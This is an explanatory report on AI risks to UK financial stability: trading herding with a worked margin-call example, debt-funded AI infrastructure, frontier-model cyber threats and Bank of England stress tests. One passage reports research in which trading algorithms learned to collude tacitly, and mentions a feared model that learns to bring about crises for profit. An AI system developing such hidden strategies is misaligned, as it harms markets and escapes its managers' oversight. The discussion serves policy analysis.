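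The code was still being planned in early December 2026. The woman in the invented case has a right to have a person reconsider the refusal only if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The code could help her by explaining how much time, information and authority an employee needs for their involvement to count as meaningful. Courts must take statutory data protection codes into account where relevant, so it would also have a firmer legal status than the FCA's examples.

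A data protection code would help the head of lending less. It can specify when a person has to be involved in a refusal, but the FCA would still have to decide whether she had done enough to prevent the model's mistake.

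## How could AI set off or worsen a financial market crisis?

The committee warned that AI-driven trading could amplify herding and, in the worst case, contribute to a financial crisis. This could happen even if every firm's AI worked as intended, because many investors could each make a sensible decision to sell and cause a crash by selling at the same time.

The FPC had described the same risk nine months earlier in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). It warned that each institution manages its own risks and may ignore what happens to the market when all the others do the same.

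### How selling feeds on itself

Funds that use the same model, or different models built from the same data, tend to get the same signal at the same time. If they all sell, there are few buyers and the price drops. Many funds also invest borrowed money, and their lenders require a fund's own money to stay above a set share of its holdings. Losses come out of the fund's own money first, so a fall in prices can push that share below the minimum. The lender then makes a margin call, a demand for more cash, and a fund with no spare cash has to sell, which lowers the price further.

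Suppose ten funds each hold £100m of the same shares, funded by £22m of its own money and £78m of loans. (All numbers in this example are invented.) Each fund's own money must be at least 20% of the value of its shares. Every £20m of net selling lowers the price by 1%, and for simplicity each sale goes through at the price just before the fall.

Then bad news arrives. If the funds have varied strategies, two might sell £20m each, four might see a bargain and buy £5m each, and the other four might do nothing. Net sales are £20m, the price falls by 1%, and every fund stays within its lender's limit.

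If all ten use the same model, and it tells each of them to sell £20m, the price falls by 10%. Each fund's remaining shares are worth £72m and it still owes £58m. Its own money is down to £14m, or 19.4% of its holdings, so it has to sell another £2m of shares to get back to 20%. The other nine have to do the same, which puts them all over the limit again:

| Round | Reason for selling | Each fund sells | All ten sell | Price falls by |
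|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's signal | £20m | £200m | 10% |
| 2 | The lender's limit | £2m | £20m | 1% |
| 3 | The lender's limit | £2.8m | £28m | 1.4% |
| 4 | The lender's limit | £3.7m | £37m | 1.9% |

By the end of the fourth round, the price is almost 14% lower, though the news has not changed. The forced sales continue until the funds have little left to sell or outsiders decide the shares are cheap.

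The shared model starts the fall, but without the loans the ten funds would have sold once and stopped. The example exaggerates the danger in one way, because real markets have many other investors, some of whom would probably buy well before the price fell 14%.

### Would AI make investors more alike?

The Bank of England suggests that AI could push investors towards similar positions if many of them rely on a few open-source or purchased models, use the same data, or settle on similar designs. When the International Monetary Fund asked people in the industry what could go wrong with generative AI in capital markets, the top answer was herding and market concentration. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, made the same prediction about neural networks in a May 2024 speech and called for a "kill switch". He described the prediction as his "intuition",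 according to BNN Bloomberg (2024), and there was little firmer evidence for it at the time.

The Bank's conversations with high-frequency trading firms and hedge funds that trade on statistical models suggest that AI may not lead all traders to act alike. These firms mostly build their models in-house, and no single technique generally beats the others, so they have no obvious design to converge on. They also have a commercial reason to differ, because a signal becomes less profitable as more people trade on it. But an ordinary investment manager who buys a model, or asks a general-purpose chatbot to interpret the news, has less control over how similar the answers are to everyone else's.

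Few firms plan to let AI agents execute trades. That limits the risk from agents, but it does less to reduce the risk of herding, in which many firms make the same trades. Firms that trade by algorithm already use established AI techniques, such as decision trees, to improve their price predictions. If ten managers approve the same model's recommendation to sell, they produce the same sales as ten agents would, only more slowly.

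The FPC reviewed the evidence again in spring 2026 and concluded that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). The committee expected the risk to grow, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

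### Automated selling before modern AI

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by almost 23%, still its largest one-day percentage fall. Many large investors were using portfolio insurance, a strategy that limited their losses by selling share futures (contracts to trade at a later date) as prices fell. This made sense for a single investor, but when many did it, each fall in the market led to more selling. Economists disagree about how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash, partly because markets also crashed in countries where hardly anyone used it.

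August 2007 is a closer match for the ten funds. Several American hedge funds that picked shares with statistical models lost heavily over three days, although the wider market was fairly calm. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo's *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) suggested that at least one large fund had sold its holdings quickly. That would have hurt other funds whose models had picked similar shares, and forced some of them to sell too. The firms had studied similar data with similar methods rather than all buying the same software, so building models in-house gives less protection than it might seem to.

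In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. US regulators put much of the blame on a program that was selling $4.1 billion of share futures. The program sold faster as trading volume rose, regardless of price, so it sped up when high-frequency traders began passing the contracts rapidly among themselves. A five-second pause in futures trading helped end the fall.

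The most recent British case involved government bonds, or gilts. After war broke out in the Middle East in 2026, some hedge funds closed positions they held in common, mostly in short-term bonds. Their net borrowing against gilts fell by £19 billion, or 21%. The interest rate on two-year UK government debt rose by one percentage point, compared with 0.61 points in the US and 0.72 in Germany. The Bank of England says selling by hedge funds amplified the moves in some markets, including the UK's, though the gilt market absorbed the selling. A few months earlier, a small number of funds had accounted for more than 90% of this borrowing, so the market was already exposed to herding before any of them used AI agents to make decisions.

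These episodes show that every step in the ten-fund example can happen. They are much weaker evidence that AI makes those steps more likely, because people and simple programs caused the episodes without modern AI. The episodes also led to some of the defences markets have now, such as automatic pauses in trading.

### Experiments with AI traders

Researchers have studied how AI traders behave in artificial markets. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School and Yan Ji of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology used reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error which actions are profitable. The algorithms had information about an asset's value and decided how much to trade. They could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

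The trading algorithms learned to collude anyway. Competing traders would normally trade heavily on good information until the price reflected it, but these algorithms held back, which kept their profits high and left prices less accurate. Dou and colleagues found that this happened in two ways. When prices were not too noisy, an algorithm could respond to signs of aggressive trading by trading aggressively itself, so the others learned that aggressive trading was unprofitable. In noisier markets, algorithms that lost money on an aggressive trade by chance permanently avoided such trades. Because they all learned in the same way, they all became too cautious.

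凤凰网 links this research to the fear that programs acting on similar signals will magnify market swings. The link is loose, because traders who collude by holding back are not panic selling. The study is better evidence for another of the FPC's worries, that AI could learn harmful strategies without its managers intending or noticing it. The study shows simple algorithms reaching a collusive result that would interest the authorities if people had arranged it, but only after a very large number of practice rounds in a market with fixed rules, conditions that real markets don't offer. It doesn't show the FPC's most alarming example, a model that learns it makes more money in a crisis and starts acting to bring one about.

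Experiments with language models have produced more comforting results. For *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve repeated a classic herding experiment with language models in place of people. Each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy, sell or stay out. The models relied mainly on their own clues and made more rational decisions than human participants had. But they could be made to herd when the researchers explicitly guided them to maximise profit.

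In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), Thomas Henning, Siddhartha Ojha, Ross Spoon and colleagues tested language models in a market where people are known to create bubbles. The models kept prices close to the asset's true value, and their strategies varied less than people's.

"Herding" can mean that traders copy each other or that they act alike because they get the same signal. Hansen and Lee tested for copying, and the models mostly didn't do it. The ten funds in the invented example don't copy each other either, but they sell together because they get the same signal. Trusting their own analysis, though sensible, doesn't prevent this if all the traders have the same analysis. The experiment gave the traders separate clues, whereas a hundred copies of one model reading the same news story may reach much the same view of it.

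Alejandro Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025) suggests that a model's instructions also affect how it trades. He gave language models different roles in a simulated stock market, such as value investor or market maker, and they kept to those roles even when this was unprofitable. Firms using the same model could therefore trade differently by giving it different instructions, though they could lose that variety if they copied each other's prompts.

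All three studies used models that are now out of date, in small artificial markets with no lenders making margin calls. Nobody has yet shown in a realistic market whether AI traders herd more or less than the people they would replace. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), the Bank's formal reply to the committee, says the Bank is trying to learn more through simulations with authorities abroad.

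### The case that AI could steady markets

If AI traders put more weight on what an asset is worth and less on what the crowd is doing, they should buy when panicking people sell. The experiments with language models give this some support. AI could also help funds notice that they have borrowed too much before a fall in prices forces them to sell. In the invented example, a fund with £35m of its own money could have sold its £20m of shares, taken the 10% loss on the rest and received no margin call. The Bank of England accepts this argument. It also repeats a suggestion from the Financial Stability Board, an international body, that AI could make investors less alike by letting managers offer each client a more personal portfolio.

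These benefits are most plausible in normal market conditions, because models learn from past data and severe crises are rare and differ from each other. The FPC notes that neural networks can behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those in their training data, and that their positions may be impossible to explain. AI could therefore make markets calmer most of the time but more fragile in a crisis. Years of calm would make this fragility hard to detect and encourage funds to borrow more.

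### When the AI companies are the problem

The committee concentrated on how financial firms use AI. It did not explore in detail another way AI could lead to a crisis, in which investors and lenders lose money on the AI industry itself. Such losses would hurt a bank that lends to data centres even if the bank used no AI.

In December 2025, seven weeks before the committee reported, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) judged that the prices of many risky assets were "materially stretched", especially shares in technology companies focused on AI. By its measures, US share prices were close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble. The Bank's *All chips in!* put AI stocks at roughly 44% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies. If those shares fell by 40% and the rest stayed the same, a fund that tracks the index would lose almost 18% of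 its value. Many British pension savers own such funds.

AI companies may earn enough to justify their high share prices, so the prices alone don't prove there is a bubble. Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey thinks AI could raise economic growth, but sees a problem with how investors value the companies. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Everybody's priced to be a winner." Even if AI is a huge success, some of the companies will lose to their competitors.

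A fall in share prices also does not necessarily cause a financial crisis. After the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, the Nasdaq, a US index with many technology companies, lost more than three-quarters of its value. Some telecoms companies that had borrowed heavily to lay cables went bankrupt, but the banking system survived. The losses of 2008 were more dangerous because many of them fell on lenders, who had themselves borrowed most of the money they lent. The risk to financial stability therefore depends heavily on how much of the AI boom is funded by debt.

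### Who lends to the data centres?

Until recently, most of the money for AI infrastructure came from the profits of a few very large technology companies, often called hyperscalers, but that is changing quickly. The Bank of England cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside sources, mostly as debt. By November 2026 the Bank expected the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year, over twice as much as the year before, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Including chipmakers and data-centre operators, the industry was borrowing more than the UK government.

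Much of the borrowing doesn't appear on the technology companies' balance sheets. A separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, borrows the money, builds the data centre and leases it to the technology company. In another invented example, a special purpose vehicle spends $10 billion on a data centre, with $2 billion from its owners and $8 billion from lenders. Five years later, it still owes $7 billion, demand for AI has disappointed, and the technology company leaves. If the building and its ageing chips are now worth $4 billion, the owners lose everything and the lenders lose $3 billion. If the technology company has guaranteed the debt, it has to cover the $3 billion, and the lenders lose money only if it can't pay.

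The Bank estimates that the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), the total includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities as well as existing debt. It is not a forecast of losses, because some of the guarantees will never cost anything and the companies expect to pay for the leases out of their revenue. The total is still useful because most of these commitments would become a burden at the same time if AI revenue fell short.

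The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". For example, financing is circular when a chipmaker invests in an AI developer that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses its investment and a customer at the same time. Opacity worsens a crisis because lenders who can't tell which borrowers are in trouble may stop lending to all of them.

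Borrowers could also default if profits from AI arrive too late. A company with loans due in 2029 might be unable to repay them even if its data centre will be very profitable in 2032. In remarks published on 9 November, Bailey listed late profits, overvalued returns and a loss of public trust among the ways AI investment could threaten stability, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

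Lenders can also lose if AI succeeds. Early in 2026, investors sold shares in software companies because they feared AI would replace the companies' products. Many of these companies had borrowed from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to businesses. The Bank of England reported that worries about these loans and others led investors in several international funds to ask for their money back, and that some funds limited withdrawals. A fund that lends to both data centres and software companies has some protection because the two are unlikely to fail for the same reason, but a recession or a rise in interest rates could hurt both.

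### How the system coped in 2026

Parts of this have already happened in mild form. Investors sold hyperscalers' shares early in the year over the growing debt and doubts about returns. By July, AI valuations were "more stretched" again, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026) reports that investors were also using much more borrowed money to buy shares than in December. Then, in one week in November, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices partly recovered.

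The Bank of England found that the year's swings had only limited effects on other markets and that the UK financial system was resilient. UK banks also have a good deal of capital to absorb losses. In the Bank's 2025 stress test, a simulated deep global recession reduced their main capital ratio from 14.5% to 11.0%, and no bank had to raise more capital. But in November the lenders to data centres had not yet faced large defaults, so the week tested the system against falling share prices but hardly against losses on that debt.

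The fall in AI shares in November also showed how the two routes to a crisis could combine. Morningstar reports that some hedge funds reduced their borrowing as the shares fell, which amplified the fall, as the forced sales did in the example of the ten funds. The Bank fears that after a bigger shock, investors with losses on shares would also sell government bonds. Some hedge funds hold both shares and gilts, so disappointing results from an American AI company could raise borrowing costs for the UK government and for people taking out mortgages.

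## How does AI change the cyber threat to banks and insurers?

The committee heard in 2025 that AI could increase the volume and scale of cyber-attacks on financial firms, according to the radio station LBC. Its report also listed new cyber defences among AI's benefits. Less than three months after the report, Anthropic, one of the six suppliers the committee had written to, withheld a new model from public release because of its hacking ability.

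In a cyber-attack on a bank, the attacker breaks into or disables the bank's own systems to steal money or data, or to stop the bank from operating. This differs from scams, which trick the bank's customers.

### Finding, exploiting and repairing flaws

Nearly all large programs contain flaws that let an outsider do something the owner never intended, such as read customers' records. Much of cyber security consists of finding these flaws, writing corrections (patches) and installing them on every affected computer before an attacker finds the flaws and works out how to use them.

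UK regulators have warned that advanced AI can let attackers exploit software flaws within hours or days rather than weeks or months, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026). Suppose a supplier publishes a patch for a program that a bank uses, and criminals learn from the announcement that unpatched copies have a flaw. If the criminals need 30 days to build a working attack and the bank needs 14 days to test and install the patch, the bank has 16 days to spare. If AI cuts the criminals' time to two days, the bank is open to attack for 12 days.

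The number of flaws matters too. If the bank can install 20 patches a week and its suppliers issue 15, it keeps up. If AI helps the suppliers find more flaws and they start issuing 50 a week, the backlog grows by 30 a week and reaches 300 after ten weeks. The bank can fix the worst flaws first, but a low rating is no longer a good reason to leave a flaw alone for months. Firms told the FCA that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, can combine several low-rated flaws into a new way in, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

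A bank cannot simply patch everything at once, because each patch changes a working system and may break it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. Spending less time on testing lets a bank install patches sooner, which makes it safer from criminals, but also makes it more likely to cause an outage itself.

### Old systems and shared software

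Some banks still depend on software that is decades old. If the supplier no longer issues patches, attackers can exploit a newly found flaw until the bank replaces the system or isolates it from anything they can reach. The software's age used to give some protection, because few criminals learned obsolete programming languages. That protection is probably shrinking, since criminals can now use language models to interpret old code.

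In a joint statement in May 2026, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury told firms to consider unsupported systems when deciding what to spend on security. They expected firms that had underinvested in the basics to become "progressively more exposed".

Many firms also build their systems from the same open-source components or buy the same programs, so an attacker who finds one flaw can use it against hundreds of them. In June 2023 criminals exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a widely used file-transfer program. Firms reported 49 cyber incidents to the FCA that month, the most in five years, according to Seers (2026), in *UK finance sector cyber incidents hit second-highest level in five years*. This was well before the current generation of AI models, but AI makes it easier to search for similar flaws.

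Shared software is also the main reason cyber-attacks concern the FPC as well as individual firms' supervisors. If one bank's app fails, most people can pay with another card, but not if the failure affects every bank. UK Finance (2026) reports that the FPC's concerns extend to telecoms, energy and AI companies. A supplier could also cause disruption by shutting down a service that many banks use, as a precaution, while it checked for intruders.

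### The response to Claude Mythos Preview

The model Anthropic held back in early April 2026 was Claude Mythos Preview. Reuters' *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic’s latest AI model* (2026) reports that within days, officials from the three authorities were in urgent talks with major banks and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-security agency. Discussion of the model also dominated the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, where officials had expected to discuss the Middle East and government debt. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reports that Bailey said regulators around the world would have to assess the threat quickly.

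Much of the UK work went through the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which the Bank co-chairs. Its members include the three authorities, the NCSC, UK Finance, eight of the biggest banks, four infrastructure providers and two insurers, according to Computing's *UK regulators set sights on Anthropic's Mythos*. The group had done some preparation before Mythos. Breeden told the committee that the group's AI taskforce had published two scenarios of attackers using new AI technologies, which firms could use to test themselves.

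On 22 April the group said the industry was "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). This was nearly the opposite of what Hillier had said in January. But the group was judging its own members and had known about the model for only about two weeks. Three weeks later, the authorities' joint statement was less reassuring about firms that had neglected the basics.

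At first, only American firms had access to Mythos. On 17 April, The Guardian's *Finance leaders warn over Mythos* (2026) reported that British institutions would get it within days, but there seems to be no public list of those that did. With access, a bank could use the model to look for flaws in its own systems before criminals had anything comparable. A bank without access had to rely on its suppliers and on whatever firms that had it chose to share.

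### How big was the jump?

The best independent evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI had found Mythos to be the "most capable model we've ever evaluated for cyber", according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. It was the first model to complete AISI's cyber range, a simulated computer network that an attacker must get through in stages.

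A real attack usually takes many steps, and failing at one can end it. A moderate improvement in a model's reliability can therefore look like a sudden leap in what it can do. If an attack has ten steps and a model succeeds at each 80% of the time, it completes the attack 11% of the time. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it completes the attack 60% of the time.

In a Bank of England letter to Hillier, Bailey wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI also evaluated in April, had shown a "step change", as Mythos had. He cited the length and complexity of the software tasks that such models could complete, and their ability to recover from errors. With two companies at about this level, restricting one model could only partly limit the threat.

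The authorities said in May that the models already had greater cyber abilities than a skilled practitioner and worked faster and at lower cost. According to UK Finance, the FPC noted in July that AISI's tests did not yet show that models could reliably break into well-defended targets. These judgements are compatible, because a model can beat most experts at finding and exploiting flaws and still fail against a bank whose staff notice the intruder and cut off access.

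The July judgement may already be out of date. In November the Bank of England reported that frontier AI had continued to improve, notably AI agents and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The maker of an open-weight model cannot withdraw a criminal's access or see how the criminal uses it. UK Finance reports that AISI's evidence suggests these models may be only four to eight months behind the best ones. If so, criminals could expect a free equivalent of Mythos at some point between August and December 2026.

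### What the defenders gain

Banks can use the same abilities to protect themselves, and they have some advantages over attackers. They can give a model their own source code and tell it which systems are critical, such as those that support payments. An outsider has to discover all this without being noticed.

Firms told the FCA that AI had improved how they find and analyse flaws, according to Regulation Tomorrow's account of an FCA review. The models worked best when firms gave them context and specialist tools, limited their actions, and had experts check the results. Some firms were starting with small, targeted projects before using AI more widely. Expert checks are essential because a flaw that looks plausible on paper may be impossible to exploit in practice. The regulators also warn that a model can give different results when it repeats the same assessment, so one clean result does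 not prove that a system has no flaws.

Finding flaws has become much easier than dealing with them. UK Finance reports that Anthropic identified 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software but had disclosed only 1,596, or about 7%. If checking each one took an hour, a person working 1,800 hours a year would need nearly 13 years to check them all, not counting repairs. The security company Palo Alto Networks listed 26 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in its May 2026 update, compared with fewer than five in a usual month. These discoveries improve security in the long run, because criminals cannot exploit a flaw once everyone has patched it, but until then each one adds to the work of every bank that uses the software.

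The Bank said in July that it was unclear whether better AI favoured attackers or defenders, according to the security publication teiss. The effect probably varies from firm to firm. A large bank with modern systems and a team that is good at fixing vulnerabilities could end up safer than it was before AI, but a small insurer with unsupported software and two security staff gains little from finding more vulnerabilities because it would struggle to fix them.

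### Guidance without new rules

The Bank of England launched the Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum in July 2026 so that firms could share what they had learned from using AI for cyber defence. According to the Bank's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026), the forum brings together systemically important banks and building societies and the firms that run shared infrastructure such as payment systems, all from groups with headquarters in the UK. The FCA, the Treasury and the NCSC also take part.

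Those criteria leave out insurers, smaller banks and the UK arms of foreign banks. The forum publishes articles on its main findings, so other firms get some of the benefit. One article, the Bank of England's *Frontier AI*, covers "harness engineering", the design of the controls and processes around a model that make it safe and useful for cyber defence.

On 19 November the PRA, the FCA and the Bank opened a joint consultation, running until 26 February 2027, on draft guidance about managing cyber risk. The draft covers governance, responding to and recovering from incidents, and risks from suppliers. *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that it clarifies how existing rules apply and adds no new ones. It is mainly for banks, building societies and insurers, but the regulators want payment firms, electronic money firms and investment exchanges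 to follow it too.

The regulators published their detailed advice on AI in a separate document on the same day. Financial News reports that these "effective practices" are not binding, do not form part of the regulators' formal expectations and are not open for formal consultation. The document recommends that firms monitor their systems continuously rather than check for flaws periodically, starting with systems that face the internet. It also recommends installing patches automatically where feasible, ideally without interrupting the service.

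This advice is sensible, but speed is hard to reconcile with control. The regulators want human oversight of AI to be "meaningful, risk-based and capable of changing outcomes". A committee that meets weekly to approve patches provides oversight, but it is of little use against an attack that takes six hours to prepare. Firms will probably have to decide in advance which repairs software may make on its own and leave riskier ones, such as changes to the main payments system, to people.

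The joint statement, the forum's articles, the FCA's review and the AI practices all come with a note that they create no new expectations. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, defended this approach in November, saying, "Our response shouldn't always be more rules." He has a point, because firms already have to keep their important services running, and a deadline for every patch could force them to install some before testing them properly. But a small firm still can't tell how quickly it has to patch to satisfy its regulator. The Bank also plans to include frontier AI in a 2027 stress test of firms' resilience, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

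Firms seem to take the threat seriously. Financial News reports that in a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of respondents thought frontier AI's hacking abilities would have a moderate or high effect on the risks they face within two years. When asked where awareness of frontier AI had most increased management attention, 64% chose finding and patching flaws. The 88% figure combines "moderate" and "high" answers, and it measures expectations rather than attacks. Firms were also answering their regulators after months of official warnings, so few were likely to say they expected no effect.

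### Has AI disrupted UK finance yet?

Nobody has publicly traced a serious disruption of UK finance to AI, but cyber incidents have become more common. Firms reported 38 to the FCA in October 2026, the second-highest monthly total in five years. That was 52% above the previous peak in May 2025, which works out at 25 incidents. Seers does not link any of the 38 to AI, and a single software flaw can sharply raise monthly totals this small, as the one in MOVEit did.

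Some of the attackers may well have used AI. Investigators may never know, because a break-in can look the same whether a person or a model found the flaw. An outage that left several banks unable to make payments for days would be much harder to overlook, whatever the cause. Even so, the Bank said in late November that AI was making cyber risk a more prominent threat to financial stability.

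## What is an AI-specific stress test, and will the Bank of England run one?

The committee wanted the authorities to find out in advance how firms would cope with shocks like these. In its second recommendation, it said the Bank of England and the FCA "must conduct AI-specific stress testing" to prepare firms for "AI-driven market shocks". The committee did not explain what the tests would involve or which firms should take part. It also set no deadline, though it did for its other two recommendations.

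The recommendation mentions only market shocks, but in her City AM article Hillier wanted to know whether firms could withstand a widespread AI outage. These need different tests, because AI could lead many investors to sell at once and push prices down while computers are working normally, whereas an outage can stop people from paying their bills with little effect on prices. By early December 2026, the Bank had scheduled a test of cyber and operational problems for 2027 but had made no firm plan for a market test.

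### The Bank's existing tests

Four of the Bank's exercises are relevant here:

| Exercise | Who takes part | What it produces | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Capital Stress Test | The seven largest UK banks and building societies | Published results for each bank | Yes |
| System-wide exploratory scenario | Around 50 firms of many kinds | A public report on the whole system | No |
| Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test | Banks and firms that run shared infrastructure | General lessons | No |
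| CBEST | One firm at a time | A private list of weaknesses to fix | No |

In the capital test, the Bank of England writes a scenario, such as a recession in which house prices fall by 28%, and each bank estimates how much it would lose. The Bank's staff check these estimates, partly with their own models, and compare each bank's remaining capital with a required minimum. A bank that falls short has to strengthen its finances. The results can also influence the rules for all banks. After the 2025 test, the Bank announced plans to reduce the capital that high street banks must hold, the first such cut since the 2008 financial crisis, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*.

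Banks calculate their losses with their own models, so the capital test could miss a fault in those models. If several banks used AI that underestimated defaults, the losses they reported in the test would be too low, unless the Bank's staff noticed.

The system-wide exploratory scenario covers a much wider range of firms, including investment funds and insurers, and has two rounds. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE launches system wide exploratory scenario exercise focussing on private markets* (2025) explains that the two rounds let the Bank take account of how firms' actions affect each other. Suppose 40 investment firms own the same kind of corporate bond. In the first round, the Bank describes a shock, and 25 of the firms reply that they would each sell £100m of bonds, or £2.5bn in total. The banks that usually buy these bonds reply that they would take only £1.6bn. Each seller had assumed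 it would find a buyer, but with too few buyers, the price would have to fall much further than any of them expected. In the second round, the Bank tells everyone about the larger fall and asks again. Some firms now reply that they would sell more, while others would buy at the lower price.

The first of these exercises ran from June 2023 to November 2024 and found a similar weakness. Robinson's *Geopolitical Threats See Greater Risks To Outlook* reported the Bank's warning that a severe shock could cause "a jump to illiquidity" in sterling corporate bonds, meaning sellers would suddenly struggle to find buyers. Firms could not pass or fail that exercise, and AIMA, a trade body for hedge funds and similar investors, says the current one also does not evaluate any individual firm's resilience or compliance.

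In the Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test, the Bank describes an attack or failure that has stopped a service, and firms explain how they would contain it, what customers would do in the meantime and when the service would resume. The 2022 scenario was an attack that corrupted retail payment data. One lesson was that a bank may do more damage by sending payments on time than by delaying them if it cannot trust its data.

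In a CBEST test, specialists first research who might want to attack the firm and how they would do it. Testers then use the same methods to try to break into the firm's live systems, and only a few of its staff know about the test. The firm agrees a plan with its regulators to fix any weaknesses the testers found. A related scheme, STAR-FS, works similarly but lets the firm organise more of the test itself.

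### Why none of them was AI-specific in January 2026

The recession in the 2025 capital test did not depend on AI. The first system-wide exercise had been about bond markets. The second had begun on 4 December 2025, less than seven weeks before the committee reported, and the Bank had not yet given participants a scenario.

The cyber tests came closer to an AI-specific stress test. CBEST testers imitate real attackers, so some may already have used AI tools, but the Bank had not designed the scheme around what AI made possible. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group's two scenarios of attackers using AI were already available, but they were meant for firms' own tests. A firm testing itself cannot find out what happens when its competitors and suppliers are in trouble at the same time.

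Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, discussed the possible value of an AI stress test in a speech in October 2024, fifteen months before the committee's report. The FPC returned to the subject in April 2025.

### Hall's evidence and the authorities' replies

The committee supported its recommendation with evidence from Jonathan Hall, the FPC member who had called for a "kill switch". On 15 October 2025, Hall said AI-specific stress tests could be "valuable". He also told the committee that the Bank's stress-testing framework "may start to incorporate AI-based scenarios". As an external member of the FPC, he could not commit the Bank. He didn't seem to think such tests were urgent, describing the systemic risks from AI as "hypothetical future worlds" that the FPC was monitoring.

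The Bank took a similar position in its formal reply of 1 April 2026. Breeden agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable for understanding AI, particularly because its future was uncertain. She said staff were already developing scenarios of how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and the main financial markets, which would feed into the Bank's existing stress tests. They were also adding AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests. The Bank was working with authorities abroad on simulations to find out when AI trading agents might herd, and whether giving the agents different goals would prevent it.

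Breeden did not promise a separate AI stress test. There is a good argument for adding AI to the existing tests, because a shock involving AI would probably coincide with other problems they already cover, such as funds that have borrowed too much. But the reply left the Bank free to decide how much AI to include. A recession scenario with one paragraph about AI shares would fit Breeden's description, and the committee would learn almost nothing from it about AI-driven trading.

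The FCA's reply was even vaguer. Regulation Tomorrow's summary of it doesn't mention an AI stress test. The closest point is that the FCA was looking for new ways to help protect the UK's cyber infrastructure from attackers who use AI.

It made sense for the committee to address its recommendation to the FCA as well as the Bank, because the FCA supervises most of the UK fund managers and trading firms that a market test would have to include. The FCA may have seen no need for a test of its own, since it already works with the Bank on system-wide exercises.

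### AI in the private-markets exercise

The current system-wide exercise is about private markets, where investors buy whole companies or lend to them directly rather than buying publicly traded shares or bonds. The Bank of England says 46 institutions are taking part, including 17 managers of private funds. The Bank collected data on these managers' investments in more than 520 UK companies before running any scenario.

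The Bank sent out the scenario on 19 June 2026. It describes a global recession over five years, about as severe as those in the Bank's other stress tests, according to the Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026). In the scenario, share prices fall by 35%, inflation rises to 7% and the UK economy shrinks by 4%, according to the Miami Herald's *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026).

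The scenario's shock affects AI through its supply chain. The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* says the shock disrupts supplies of technology hardware in particular. Claims Journal reports that AI companies' valuations fall and AI development slows.

The exercise will therefore provide some evidence on one of the dangers described earlier, that investors and lenders lose money because the AI industry disappoints. Information technology is one of the five sectors that together make up over 85% of the private investments the Bank examined. But the exercise does not focus on infrastructure or venture capital, so it probably leaves out most lending to data centres and most investments in AI start-ups. It also cannot show how private lenders would cope if AI advanced so fast that it put software companies out of business, because AI is held back in this scenario.

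Above all, AI doesn't make any of the decisions in the scenario. Participants calculate how a recession would affect them and say what they would do. A fund that had never used AI could complete the exercise, and its answers would be just as useful.

The Bank's next system-wide exercise could cover turmoil caused by AI. Claims Journal carried a Bloomberg report in October in which a person familiar with the matter said this was among the options. A second person said the Bank had made no decisions, and a third said there were other possible subjects.

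Even if the Bank chooses AI for a third exercise, the committee will have to wait for the findings. The first exercise took seventeen months, and the second is running late. AIMA had expected the scenario in the first quarter of 2026 and initial findings in the third, but the first round was still finishing in late October. The Bank now expects to publish the final report in the first half of 2027. If a third exercise started in July 2027 and took as long as the first, its findings would arrive around the end of 2028, almost three years after the committee's recommendation.

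### What a market test would need

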